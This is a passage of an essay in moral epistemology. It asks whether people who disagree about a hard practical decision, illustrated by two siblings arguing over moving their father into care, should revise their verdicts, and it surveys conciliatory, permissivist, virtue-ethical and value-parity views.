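Anna has to consider the promise, the falls, the wandering at night, how frightened her father might be in a strange place, and how much the family would have to give up to look after him at home. She has no way to calculate how many falls outweigh a promise. If she and Ben weigh these things differently, nobody can point to the step where either of them went wrong, as someone could if they had added up a restaurant bill differently.

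The fourth premise is the weak one. Anna may have made a mistake that nobody can point out, and she can have reason to think so without knowing where it is. When two equally reliable people disagree about a yes-or-no question, the formula gives each a 1/2 chance of being right, whether or not anyone can find the error.

Complexity does affect how much peers have to revise. Suppose two peers are each right about easy questions 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on fewer than one easy question in ten, and when they do, each should drop from a credence of 0.95 to 0.5. If the questions are so complex that each peer is right only 60 per cent of the time, they will disagree on almost half of them, and each should drop only from 0.6 to 0.5. This may be partly why the manager's firmness seems sensible. He and his coach have often disagreed about pitchers,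 so he learns little from one more disagreement.

The revision is small, however, only because he was not very confident to begin with. If he is right about such decisions 60 per cent of the time but feels 95 per cent sure of this one, he was probably overconfident before the coach disagreed. Even a small revision, from 0.6 to 0.5, takes him from thinking that the change was probably right to having no opinion about which choice is better. Small revisions also add up. If five coaches, each right 60 per cent of the time and judging independently, all want to keep the pitcher in, the manager's credence should fall from 0.6 to about 0.16.

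It also isn't obvious why complexity should protect moral judgments from revision when it doesn't protect other judgments. Forecasters and doctors, too, weigh many considerations without being able to explain exactly how, but Christensen's examples of disagreement among them are some of the more persuasive ones for the conciliatory view.

Gowans could strengthen the argument by claiming, as a permissivist would, that when considerations are this varied, the evidence makes either verdict reasonable. But complexity alone doesn't establish this, since a tax return can be complicated and still have only one correct total. The claim might hold if a promise and a risk of injury have no common measure, but that would need its own defence.

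### People and instruments

Another reply is that the calculation treats Anna and Ben like two thermometers, each with a certain chance of giving the right reading, when they are people trying to understand a situation. Marušić and White (2023) develop an objection of this kind in *Disagreement and alienation*, although they apply it to belief in general and not only to complex decisions.

Anna would normally reason from facts about her father, concluding that he needs care because he falls and wanders at night. Marušić and White argue that the equal weight view would require her to reason about herself instead, starting from the fact that she has concluded he needs care and asking how often people like her are right. They call this a kind of alienation from her own judgment. They point out that nobody could always reason this way, because at some point a person has to draw a conclusion and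 not just observe that she is inclined to draw it.

Marušić and White use this idea to answer a thought experiment by the philosopher Earl Conee. In it, you learn that equally capable and well-informed experts disagree about some claim, X, which gives you no better reason to accept X than to reject it. You then learn that you are one of the experts who accept it. Conee thinks this makes no difference. Marušić and White reply that it depends on how you learn it. If you still don't know what X is, accepting it gives you no reason to favour it. But if you find out by learning what X is, you will remember the arguments that convinced you, and it would be natural to think that you have better reason to accept X than to deny it.

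Anna knows exactly what she and Ben disagree about, so she also remembers her arguments. But, like Christensen's forecasters, she could have predicted that she would find her own arguments convincing. Favouring her own side may be natural, but that doesn't settle whether she should do it.

Marušić and White also argue that treating other people's opinions as evidence interferes with reasoning with them. They imagine two people investigating a jewel theft, one of whom suspects the butler and the other the nephew. If you treat your partner's opinion as a sign that the butler did it, you are treating him as another clue, like the footprints in the garden. Your partner can't share that reason, because he bases his belief on the evidence, not on his own opinion. Marušić and White think people who inquire together should set aside facts about who believes what and look again at the original evidence,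 because they want to reach the same conclusion for the same reasons.

This helps Gowans less than it might seem to, because Marušić and White think that partners in an inquiry should both suspend judgment until they can reach a conclusion together, rather than stand firm. Their reason is ethical, since they think partners must answer to each other for what they think. They compare this with a case of Mark Schroeder's, in which a doctor has sent a growth on your skin to be tested. Your earlier growths were all harmless, so you have excellent grounds for thinking that this one is too, but it makes sense to wait for the result before making up your mind. The coming result is a reason to wait, though it isn't evidence either way. In the version of the case where Anna and Ben must decide together, on Marušić and White's view, both should suspend judgment and go over the considerations again while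 their father stays at home.

Marušić and White's view is more useful to Gowans where people are not trying to reach a joint conclusion. Suppose you work carefully through a paper by David Lewis and remain unconvinced. They say it would hardly be reasonable to change your mind just because Lewis was a first-rate philosopher. He offered his arguments, not his reputation, as reasons to agree with him. When Anna alone has authority, she might treat Ben the same way. Once she has heard him out and answered him as well as she can, she could keep her verdict without also counting his disagreement against it.

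Even so, one can reason with people and also notice how often they are right. Marušić and White accept that a person may have to stop relying on her ability to reason if she has reason to think it is thoroughly impaired. They distinguish this from merely taking seriously the possibility of a mistake. But, as Chaturvedi and Kashyap's example of the logician suggests, it is hard to see why a 50 per cent chance of being wrong should matter only when a drug is the cause. It might be disrespectful to treat Ben as a piece of evidence, but that doesn't change how likely she is to be right.

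The calculation doesn't require people to be like thermometers anyway. If a club reviewed every disagreement between the manager and the coach and found that each had been right half the time, that would be true whether they worked from a checklist or from a feel for the game. Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, similarly insists that moral judgment is fallible in the way that other thinking is.

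In a postscript, Marušić recalls that he first based his argument on the idea that beliefs involve commitment, as promises and decisions do, and that people who treat their beliefs as mere facts about themselves are evading that commitment. When he presented this in 2016, the philosopher Baron Reed objected that commitment to a belief holds only "for good times", and that we should let a belief go if we have reason to think it is mistaken. Marušić found the objection devastating. It also counts against the argument from role, because a manager's responsibility may give him reason to stick to a decision through moments of doubt, but it can't by itself give him reason to stop doubting.

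### Goals and records

A baseball manager and his coach both want to win, so when they disagree about how to do it, there is presumably a fact about which choice gives the team the better chance. Anna and Ben may not share such a clear goal. They could agree about everything that would happen to their father in either place and still disagree about how much the promise matters.

This difference affects what the comparison can establish. If the manager may keep his verdict, it can't be because his question has no right answer. So baseball is, in one way, a harder case for the steadfast view than morality, where a defender might deny that one of the two people must be wrong. But a defender who relies on that denial can't draw support for it from the manager's case, and needs a separate argument about morality.

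Managers also have a record of results. If a manager learned that he had been right in two-thirds of his disagreements with the coach, he could reasonably trust himself the next time. But the coach would then no longer be his peer, so this wouldn't be an example of what Gowans is defending. Even baseball records are hard to interpret, because the result of a game doesn't reliably show whether a decision was good. Suppose one person is right 60 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent, and they make separate sets of decisions. Even if someone could mark every decision right or wrong, it would take roughly 1,500 from each to distinguish them by the usual statistical standards.

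Anna will make this decision about her father once and will never find out how he would have fared if she had chosen differently. Without a track record, she can't prove that Ben is her equal or that she is a good judge of such matters herself, so the lack of a record gives her no reason to favour her own verdict over his. It might well be a reason to have been less confident from the start.

The manager also has only a minute or two before the next batter, and he would be useless if he reopened the question every time someone on the bench objected. Anna probably has weeks, so she can ask for another assessment, consult her aunt, or pay someone to stay overnight and see whether that helps. If the manager's firmness seems reasonable because he has so little time, it doesn't follow that Anna's would be.

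### Disagreements about how to do something

Practical wisdom may be partly a skill, as managing pitchers is. If Anna's wisdom is an ability to care well for a frail parent, then perhaps it is a mistake to ask how far she should lower her credence in some claim. Carter and Pritchard (2016), in *Intellectual Humility, Knowledge-How, and Disagreement*, consider what peers should do when they disagree about how to do something.

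The answer depends on what it is to know how to do something. Intellectualists think it is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, a pianist who knows how to play the first movement of the *Moonlight Sonata* knows that a particular way of playing it is a way for him to play it. If an equally good pianist insists on different notes, he can respond as he would to any other disagreement, by lowering his credence. Anti-intellectualists think that knowing how to do something is a matter of having certain abilities. This makes the disagreement more puzzling, since it isn't clear what it would mean to be less confident in an ability in the way one can be less confident in a claim.

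Carter and Pritchard offer the anti-intellectualist an answer based on an imaginary bomb, which can be disarmed only by cutting 20 wires in the right order. Reddy and Whitey are equally skilled and well informed, and both know that only one sequence works, but Reddy would cut the red wire last and Whitey would cut the white one. Carter and Pritchard think Reddy should keep his own method but use it in a narrower range of situations, giving it up first where the risk is greatest. They think switching to Whitey's method would be too deferential, and carrying on exactly as before would be dangerously arrogant. If Reddy was once willing to volunteer to disarm a live bomb with other experts standing by, he should now at least leave it to them. He may still use his method on a toy bomb, or where there is only a tiny chance that the bomb is real. Someone who started out less confident, and would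 have used the method only at medium risk, should become more reluctant to use it even there.

Carter and Pritchard start from the idea that disagreement with a recognised peer calls for some humility, and Gowans could deny that it always does. But their argument suggests that he can't escape the conciliatory view just by pointing out that practical wisdom is a skill. If people have to conciliate about what they believe, they can do something similar about what they know how to do. Whatever skill Anna relies on, it has also led her to a verdict, and she can be more or less confident in that verdict.

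If Anna followed their proposal, she would rely less on her own way of judging when a mistake would do the most harm, and moving a frightened man out of his home is surely such a case. But Reddy can step aside for another expert, whereas Anna can step aside only for Ben, and doing nothing would keep her father at home. She can still look for a less risky way to act on her judgment, such as arranging a short trial stay before giving up the house, though even that would break the promise.

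Carter and Pritchard don't say exactly how far Reddy should retreat. They think he needs practical wisdom to decide, because no simple rule will settle it. Gowans could argue that if the right amount of humility is a matter for wise judgment, two wise people might revise by different amounts without either being at fault. But Carter and Pritchard's proposal still requires both to retreat at least a little.

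Carter and Pritchard also point out that people who prefer different methods don't disagree unless at least one of them thinks the other's method is wrong. They give the example of driving from New York to Los Angeles, where one route may be safer and another quicker. Two drivers could still argue about which route is correct if both mistakenly assumed that only one was. If Anna and Ben are like these drivers, each should stop believing that the other's choice would be wrong, but Anna can still believe that moving their father is a good choice, and Ben can still believe that keeping him at home is.

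## Whether two verdicts can both be right or reasonable

The conciliatory argument assumes that when Anna and Ben disagree about their father, at least one of them has made a mistake. Perhaps neither has. It might be right to move him and also right to keep him at home, just as two roads can both be good ways to get to Los Angeles. Or there might be only one right choice, but the evidence might be so inconclusive that Anna can rationally believe one thing and Ben the opposite. Jurors at the same trial may be in this position. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so if the jurors disagree, some of them are wrong, but they may all be reasonable.

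Someone could accept either of these ideas and reject the other. A philosopher who thinks several choices can be right might still hold that the evidence never supports more than one opinion about which choices those are. People who think two reasonable jurors can disagree about whether a defendant is guilty still think only one of the jurors is right.

### Virtue without rules

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) compares virtue to a perceptual capacity. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, and that is her reason for acting kindly. Besides being sensitive to people's feelings, she has to be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than the fact that another will be upset. McDowell infers that nobody can fully possess kindness without fairness, or any one virtue without the others. He therefore thinks of virtue as a single, complex ability to recognise what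 situations require.

McDowell doubts that anyone could write this ability down as a set of rules, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike even their author as wrong. Anna and Ben might both accept that people should keep promises to their parents unless doing so puts the parents in serious danger, but they would still have to judge whether two falls amount to serious danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the growth of medical ethics in the 1960s and 1970s tended to support McDowell's view, as philosophers who agreed on general rules took opposite sides in particular controversies.

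McDowell argues that Anna's verdict need not be a matter of taste just because no rule settles what she should do. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he did earlier ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on people's shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, so moral judgment is no less rational for depending on a sense of this kind.

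In hard cases, arguments run out and people end up saying "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks a judgment can still be correct in such cases, even though no rule or proof establishes it. He rejects both the view that someone could in principle state a rule that would settle the matter and the view that there is nothing to see and people just have to decide what to say.

His claim about rules therefore doesn't show that Anna and Ben could both be right. Like the argument from complexity, it explains why neither can prove the other wrong. Other parts of his account count against the idea that both are right. He holds that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct, and that a virtuous person sees the decisive consideration as silencing the others, not just outweighing them. A courageous person who sees that she must stand her ground doesn't regard the danger as any reason to run away. If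 the danger to Anna's father silences the promise in the same way, Ben, who is still moved by the promise, isn't seeing the situation as a fully virtuous person would.

Several critics have complained that an account like this encourages people to dismiss those who disagree with them. Anna, for example, could say that Ben can't see what matters. Bridget Clarke, in *Virtue and disagreement* (2010), agrees that this criticism would be devastating if true, but argues that it overlooks important features of the Aristotelian account and is entirely unwarranted.

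McDowell's article gives her defence some support. He thinks people can often say more than "Don't you see?" They can describe the case in a new way or discuss the point of the idea they are arguing about, and he counts both as appeals to reason even though neither compels agreement as a proof does. Ben might describe what it would be like for their father to wake at night in a room he didn't recognise. Anna might ask what their father was afraid of when he asked for the promise, and whether he would still have asked for it if he had known about the falls. McDowell also says that seeing a situation properly can take effort, so even a virtuous person won't always know at a glance what to do. Anna therefore has reason to suspect her own first impressions as well as Ben's.

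Clarke thinks a better objection to the Aristotelian account is that it does too little to help people resolve disputes. This objection applies to Anna and Ben, who have described the case to each other in every way they can think of and still disagree.

### When virtuous people choose differently

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a dilemma as a situation in which someone is required to do each of two things and can do either but not both. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the Greek troops to Troy. Virtue ethicists try to show that many such conflicts are only apparent. They might say, for example, that loyalty to a parent doesn't require keeping a promise that has become dangerous to him, so that loyalty and compassion both favour moving Anna's father. But this strategy may not work in every case.

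Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that some dilemmas can't be resolved. In *Fallacies and moral dilemmas*, she criticises other moral theorists for overlooking this possibility, and argues that virtue ethics can easily accept it. One of her examples is close to Anna's situation. A woman has to decide whether doctors should keep her unconscious mother alive for another year or stop treatment now, and she may have no decisive reason to choose either. Hursthouse thinks that two virtuous people could make opposite choices in this case and both act well.

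This seems to follow from her account of right action. Van Zyl's *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* quotes that account, on which an action is right if and only if it is "what a virtuous person would characteristically" do in the circumstances. But if some virtuous people would stop the treatment and others would continue it, there is no one thing that a virtuous person would do. The natural remedy is to count an action as right if a virtuous person *might* do it, and as required only if every virtuous person would. Stopping and continuing the treatment are then both right, and neither is required.

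Even so, Anna can't infer that both choices are right just because she and Ben are virtuous and disagree. They are virtuous in the way that real admirable people are, so one of them might have made a mistake. To apply Hursthouse's account, Anna would need to know that both verdicts came from virtue and neither from a blind spot.

According to the Stanford entry on virtue ethics, Christine Swanton thinks that virtues are traits that make people responsive to the demands of the world. On her view, an action is right if it achieves what the relevant virtues aim at, and a virtuous person can fail to achieve this. If compassion aims at relieving the father's distress, then moving him is compassionate in Swanton's sense only if it does relieve his distress, however compassionate Anna is. Two virtuous people could disagree because one of them had missed the target without being a worse person. They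 could also disagree because different virtues had different targets, such as relieving distress and honouring a bond, but on Swanton's view that would not settle whether both actions were right overall.

Virtue might also take more than one form. Hursthouse argues that the virtues are traits that tend to benefit the people who have them. Copp and Sobel (2004) object in *Morality and Virtue* that several incompatible kinds of character might each do this, in which case her argument would suggest that virtue is "multifarious and disunified". Anna might then be an excellent person of a protective kind and Ben of a loyal kind. This would help explain their disagreement, but McDowell would reply that someone who is loyal but not sufficiently protective isn't fully virtuous.

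Some of what looks like disagreement between them may come from judging different things. Van Zyl discusses Michael Walzer's example of a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel leader to find out where bombs are hidden, although he believes torture is always abominable. Hursthouse distinguishes between making the right decision and acting well, and thinks someone in a case like this can make the right decision yet do something too terrible to call right. Van Zyl argues that she should say the politician acts well, since he does what a virtuous person would do in his circumstances and isn't to blame for being in them. On either view, the politician should feel sorrow, but his sorrow doesn't show that he decided wrongly. In the same way, Anna may be right that she should break the promise even if Ben is right that breaking it would be terrible. If that is all Ben means, neither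 of them has to revise.

### Winch and Captain Vere

In discussing Captain Vere, Peter Winch proposes a different way for two people to reach opposite conclusions and both be right. In Melville's *Billy Budd*, a petty officer falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering, so he strikes the man and accidentally kills him. Naval law punishes this with death. Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God, but also that his duty as an officer is to enforce the law, and he has Billy hanged.

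In *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), Winch explained how he could refuse to condemn Billy without implying that Vere was wrong. He thought that people facing such a decision partly discover something about themselves, namely what is morally possible for them. Vere discovered that he had to enforce the law, and Winch thought that he himself would have discovered that he couldn't. Winch didn't mean that any sincere decision is right for the person who makes it, since someone who sent Billy to his death without much thought would not have been facing the decision seriously.

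Critics can ask whether Winch's character is relevant to what he should do. If it is, then his situation differs from Vere's in a relevant way, and a single principle could cover both men, such as that people should not do what would destroy their integrity. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make the same action right for one man and wrong for the other. People could also mistake weakness for moral impossibility, as when a manager feels he "just can't" dismiss an incompetent surgeon but is only afraid of a scene.

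Even if Winch is right, his claim fits Anna and her neighbour Clara better than Anna and Ben, because Anna and Clara are each deciding what to do about their own father. Ben could take Winch's attitude in the version of the case where only Anna has authority, but he would then no longer be telling her that she shouldn't move their father. When the siblings have to decide together, he can't take that attitude, because they need a single answer about what they should do.

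### Options on a par

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". People usually overlook this possibility and assume that one option must be better or that the two must be equally good. When two options are on a par, slightly improving one need not make it better than the other, as it would if they were exactly equal, so a slight improvement can be used to test for equality.

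Suppose someone has to choose between a career in law and a career in music, and after careful thought judges that neither would be better. The law firm then offers her another $500 a year. That makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but she may reasonably deny that it is now better than the musical one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to the legal career would have made it better than the musical one. So if she is right, they were not equally good.

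The test doesn't prove that the two careers are on a par, because its result has other possible explanations. One career may be better although she can't tell which, and she may be wrong to deny that the extra money settles the matter. It may be indeterminate whether one career is better, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Or the careers may not be comparable.

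Chang argues against the last explanation with an example. Suppose a care home is so squalid that it would clearly be worse for Anna's father than staying where he is. Someone could improve it a little at a time, with cleaner rooms, then better food, then more staff, until it became the good home that Anna and Ben visited. If the squalid home is comparable with staying where he is, it seems odd that one small improvement could make comparison impossible. Chang infers that the good home is comparable too. A critic can reply that many small improvements may together make a difference that no single one makes, as removing hairs one by one eventually makes a man bald.

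If care and home are on a par, that would explain why neither sibling can find a decisive argument, and why small discoveries, such as a nicer garden at the care home, don't help. A large change could still settle the question. If their father were falling every night, care might be clearly better.

### If either choice is permissible

Chang's view supports neither Anna's verdict nor Ben's. Anna thinks moving their father is better, and Ben thinks keeping him at home is better. If the two options are on a par, neither is better, and both siblings are wrong.

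The same problem arises whenever both choices are permissible, whatever makes them so. If Anna may keep her father at home, it is false that she must move him, and if she may move him, it is false that she must keep him at home. So when both choices are permissible, "he must go into care" and "he must stay" are both false, and Anna and Ben should both replace their verdicts with "either is permissible". This is a bigger revision than the equal weight view requires, because that view would leave Anna about as confident in her own verdict as in Ben's rather than have her reject both.

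Anna also can't defend her verdict by suggesting that there *may* be two right choices. Suppose that before thinking about the case, her credence is 0.4 that care is required, 0.4 that home is required, and 0.2 that either is permissible. If one choice is required, she and Ben are each right 90 per cent of the time. If either is permissible, people looking for a single answer favour each half the time. Suppose also that she and Ben reach their verdicts independently. Reaching a verdict in favour of care should raise her credence that care is required to 0.72. When she learns that Ben favours home, that credence should fall to about 0.30, and her credence that either choice is permissible should rise to about 0.41, so their disagreement is evidence that both of them were wrong to look for a single answer.

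The objection doesn't apply to some pairs of verdicts. "Anna may move him" and "Anna may keep him at home" can both be true, and so can "moving him would be safer" and "keeping him at home would be more loyal". The two verdicts Winch discussed can also both be true, because each is about what a different person should do. But the claims in each of these pairs are compatible, so the siblings could accept both and stop disagreeing.

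A verdict that one option is *best* can still be right even if the other is permissible. Care might be somewhat better for Anna's father, although keeping him at home would still be good enough. Anna could then stand by her verdict that she should move him, if she meant only that this would be best. But Ben would have to revise his verdict that she should keep him at home, if he meant that this would be best.

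A genuine dilemma, as the Stanford entry defines it, avoids the objection in another way. If Anna is required both to move her father and to keep him at home, then "he must go into care" and "he must stay" are both true. Each sibling could keep their verdict, though each would have to stop denying the other's. This is hard to accept, because whatever Anna does, she will fail to do something she is required to do. It also means giving up the ordinary assumption that people are at least allowed to do what they must do.

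The idea that more than one action can be right may therefore help Anna and Ben end their disagreement. It gives little support to Gowans, who needs a case in which their verdicts really conflict and neither verdict has to change.

### More than one rational belief

The other way to defend both siblings is to accept that one is wrong but deny that either is irrational. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim rational. Permissivism denies this. Gideon Rosen points out that a jury can split without any of its members being unreasonable (quoted in Simpson 2013, *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*).

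Two people with the same evidence might reasonably differ because one cares more about believing what is true and the other about avoiding false beliefs. The first might then form a belief while the second suspends judgment. But this doesn't explain how they could form opposite beliefs, as Anna and Ben have.

Different starting points could explain it. Suppose Anna begins with a credence of 0.4 that care is right, and Ben with 0.3. They then learn facts about their father that are twice as likely if care is right as if it is wrong. Anna's credence should rise to about 0.57 and Ben's to about 0.46. The same evidence makes both more confident that care is right, but Anna now thinks it is probably right and Ben still thinks it is probably wrong. If both starting points were reasonable, it is hard to say that either has responded irrationally.

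Defenders of uniqueness doubt that both starting points could be reasonable. Roger White, in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), argues that if the evidence allowed either belief, forming one by weighing the evidence would be no better than taking a pill that produced one of the two at random. Either method would give you a rational belief, and neither would seem more likely to give you a true one. Permissivists can reply that, given Anna's standards for weighing evidence, only one of the two beliefs is rational for her, and the pill might give her the other. This reply works best while Anna has no reason to compare her standards with anyone else's.

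### When each knows that the other is reasonable

Permissivism gives Anna less reason to keep her verdict once she knows that Ben's is as rational as hers. If permissivism is true, Ben may not have reasoned badly, but it doesn't follow that Anna is more likely to be right. The formula for two equally reliable people depends on how often each is wrong, whether or not the errors come from bad reasoning. If she and Ben are equally likely to be right when they disagree, her credence in her own verdict should still be about 0.5.

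Simpson describes an ordinary disagreement that supports this. Two friends had lunch together last week, and one remembers that they had sandwiches while the other remembers sushi. Before they compared memories, each was reasonable to trust their own. Neither has reasoned badly, but Simpson thinks it would be dogmatic for either to remain confident. He says much the same about two people who see different horses win a photo finish. In such cases people have to revise beliefs that were reasonable until they disagreed. So even if Anna's verdict was reasonable before she spoke to Ben, it may not be reasonable afterwards.

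If Anna says that her standards are more likely than Ben's to lead to the truth, she is no longer treating him as a peer, and she needs a reason for that.

A more promising reply is that permissivism also applies to the evidence Anna has after speaking to Ben, which includes his disagreement. That evidence might still make a range of credences rational. Suppose that before they talked, the evidence allowed any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 that care was right, and that their disagreement narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55. Anna could then settle at 0.55 and Ben at 0.45. Each would have become less confident but could keep their verdict. This would establish the modest version of Gowans's thesis.

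Permissivists would still have to explain why the range should include credences on both sides of 0.5 after the siblings have taken each other's opinions into account. If the disagreement should bring both of them to exactly 0.5, neither can keep a verdict. Even if the range does include both sides, Anna's confidence will be much closer to that of someone with no opinion than to the 0.9 she started with.

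Disagreements about moral and political questions feel very different from disagreements about lunch. In another of Simpson's examples, someone discusses socialised healthcare with a friend who turns out to be well informed, has thought the matter through and can answer many of her criticisms. Simpson says it would seem "spineless" for her to revise her view just because of this. A permissivist could explain the difference by saying that there are several rational opinions about healthcare but only one about lunch. But the two friends at lunch could both be reasonable at first too, so the difference can't just be that nobody is at fault in the healthcare case.

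Simpson considers why giving way on such questions seems wrong. People's moral and political beliefs are part of how they see themselves, and it seems bad to change them only because others disagree. Serious debate also benefits from people who are committed to their views. Someone with a conviction should be ready to defend it and answer objections, rather than wait to see which side wins. But Simpson admits that none of this is good reason to think that people who stand firm are more likely to be right or to have responded correctly to the evidence.

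Another possible difference is that people already know others disagree about healthcare, whereas a disagreement about lunch surprises them. Simpson replies that people can still learn from meeting a particular opponent. Someone may assume that those who disagree with her are confused or haven't heard the best arguments, and then meet a person who argues as well as she does. Anna always knew that some families keep frail parents at home against advice. It may still surprise her that Ben, who knows everything she knows about their father, thinks their family should do the same.

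Simpson also rejects the explanation that people in complex disputes are rarely peers. Two people who disagree about healthcare are probably not exactly equal in knowledge and every relevant ability. But to stand firm, one of them needs a reason to think that the *other* is less well placed, and knowing only that they aren't exactly equal doesn't give her one. Simpson ends without explaining why it could be reasonable to stand firm about healthcare but not about lunch, and permissivism doesn't clearly explain it either.

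### What to think of someone who won't come round

Suppose Anna and Ben talk everything through and both keep their verdicts. In *Ethics and Epistemic Hopelessness*, Fritz (2020) asks what people in this position should think of each other. Anna might think Ben is missing some information or has made an error in reasoning. She might also think he wouldn't agree with her even if he knew more and reasoned better. In Fritz's terms, she would then regard him as "epistemically hopeless" on this question, meaning he can't come to see the truth by rational means.

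Fritz doesn't mean this as an insult to Ben's intelligence, since a person can follow good rules for forming and revising beliefs and still end up with a false one. Fritz notes that this is possible even if uniqueness is true. The evidence may support only one attitude, but someone could meet every standard of good reasoning procedure and fail to reach it. So Anna doesn't have to be a permissivist to think that Ben is reasoning impeccably and will never agree with her.

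If she does think this, she can no longer sincerely offer him arguments in the hope of convincing him that their father should move. If she still wants to change his mind, she will have to manage or manipulate him. Fritz compares this with P. F. Strawson's "objective attitude", in which we treat someone as an object to handle or cure rather than a person to reason with. But giving up on Ben about one claim is much more limited, because Anna can still reason with him about related matters, such as which care home is best or how their father would cope with a new routine.

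She can also remain close to him. Fritz imagines a friend called Wes who believes all taxation is wrong. After many long conversations, you decide that more discussion wouldn't change his mind. You may still enjoy his company, trust him and agree with him about most other moral questions. Fritz sees nothing defective in such a friendship.

Still, Fritz thinks it can be morally wrong to give up on someone when a decision depends on whether they could change their mind. In his example, your cousin Gary has wronged your uncle Matias but doesn't believe it. Your aunt Sofia, who is insightful and persuasive, has argued carefully with Gary and failed to convince him. You would probably fail too, but there is a small chance you could convince him and he would apologise. If that chance makes it worth trying, you shouldn't treat Gary as beyond persuasion. You can be very confident that you will fail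 without treating the matter as settled, just as someone can buy a lottery ticket while thinking it will almost certainly lose. Fritz adds that people who regard an effort as doomed tend to stop making it.

When Anna and Ben have to decide together, Ben's agreement would end the deadlock that keeps their father at home. Even a small chance of persuading him could matter a great deal, so Anna has a moral reason not to give up on persuading him. Ben has a similar reason not to give up on persuading her if he wants them to share the decision. When Anna alone has authority, less depends on whether Ben can change his mind about what she should do. She might still have reason to keep trying to persuade him if his agreement would make him more willing to visit the care home and help their father settle in.

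Fritz rejects the stronger view that it is always wrong to give up hope of persuading someone. Sometimes nothing important depends on persuading them, and people may reasonably have better things to do than keep arguing. But he thinks it is hard to get strong evidence about what a person would believe if they knew much more or reasoned much better. Ben has defended his verdict against several of Anna's objections, but that doesn't show he would defend it against every possible objection. Anna may therefore be justified in thinking that he won't change his mind this month, but not in thinking that nothing could ever change it.

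Fritz's description applies to Ben only if Anna's verdict is true. If either choice is permissible, she and Ben are both failing to see that. If his verdict is true, she may be the one whom no argument can persuade. Fritz observes that someone can regard an opponent as perfectly informed and rational without thinking him equally likely to be right. That would let Anna respect Ben's reasoning and keep her verdict, but she would need some reason to think her moral judgment is more accurate than his.

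## Whether a person who disagrees about morals is still a peer

If Anna could show that Ben was a worse judge of such questions, she would have reason to trust her own verdict over his. He would then not be her peer, and the conciliatory view wouldn't require her to give their verdicts equal weight. Some defenders of that view think people are often in this position when they disagree about morality.

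Elga uses this idea to answer an objection he calls the problem of spinelessness. Suppose your friends disagree about some basic ethical claim, and you think they are all as thoughtful, well informed and honest as you are. The equal weight view seems to require you to suspend judgment about that claim and almost every other controversial one. Elga agrees that this would be absurd but denies that his view requires it. You may admire these friends' minds without thinking that they would be as likely as you to be right if you disagreed.

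### Disagreements that come in clusters

If you and a friend get different answers when you multiply 5,243,324 by 922, you can judge how good she is at multiplication from her training and past results, without relying on your own answer. Elga contrasts this with a dispute about abortion between a woman and her friend Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are prominent in the correct ethical theory, and the woman thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Independence requires her to set aside her reasoning about abortion, but she can still use her opinions on the other questions to conclude that Beth is unlikely to be right about abortion.

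Elga suggests a way to test whether you regard someone as a peer. Suppose a clever, well-informed friend has a basic political outlook opposite to yours, and there is a tricky political question that neither of you has considered. If you would expect to be right if you disagreed about it, you don't regard your friend as a peer on that question.

Disagreement with someone like this can even make you more confident. Suppose the woman thinks she is right about nine in ten questions of this kind and that Beth is right about three in ten. If their errors are independent, then learning that Beth disagrees should raise her confidence from 0.9 to about 0.95. Elga accepts this and concludes that the people we count as peers on controversial questions tend to share our opinions, so we have to suspend judgment less often than the objection suggests.

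Beth can reason the same way about the woman. Elga's reply is also in tension with his own argument for the equal weight view, which was that you can't learn that someone is a worse judge just by disagreeing with them repeatedly. If the woman once regarded Beth as her peer on souls, infants and rights, she should have thought they were equally likely to be right, so she couldn't have counted Beth's answers as mistakes. Elga's reply therefore helps her only if she already had reason to trust Beth less, or if she may trust her own moral outlook from the start without any independent reason.

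### Where one dispute ends and another begins

Fritz (2016), in *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness*, argues that conciliationists face a problem whether they define a dispute narrowly or widely. Elga defines it narrowly, so that the woman and Beth are disputing only abortion, while a wide definition would also include souls, infants and rights.

On the narrow definition, the woman may use Beth's opinions about the other questions as evidence against her. Fritz objects that this risks licensing dogmatism. The woman could, for example, dismiss Beth's opinion about abortion because Beth is wrong about souls, and then dismiss her opinion about souls because she is wrong about abortion. Although the woman never uses an opinion to defend itself, she can use her opinions to defend each other, so nobody who rejects enough of them can give her reason to doubt any.

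He also objects that the narrow definition makes too much depend on a superficial choice of how to describe the dispute. Suppose Anna and Ben disagreed last year about whether to tell their father his diagnosis. Anna may count that against Ben's judgment now if she regards it as a separate dispute, but she has to set it aside if she regards it as part of one long dispute about how far to respect their father's wishes. Ben is just as good a judge whichever description she chooses, so it would be odd if her choice affected how confident she should be.

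A wide definition avoids these problems, and Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, explains how it could still limit conciliation. She thinks disagreement should make you less confident only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely as you to be right. The more you disagree about, the more you have to set aside, and the less you have left to base that judgment on. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. The first agrees with you about every other moral question, the second disagrees about many of them, and the third is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees about all of them. The first should trouble you most and the sociopath least, because once you set aside everything you and he dispute, you have no reason to think he is a good judge of morality.

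Someone might reply that you should still lose confidence, because you also have no independent reason to think *you* are a good judge. Vavova thinks this asks too much. By that standard, if you met someone who disagreed with you about everything, moral or not, you would have to abandon all your beliefs, because you would have nothing left to defend them with. That would be a general scepticism, which has little to do with the evidence that disagreement provides.

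The second half of Fritz's argument is that even the wide definition leaves people with good reason to trust most of their moral opponents. His reasoning could run as follows:

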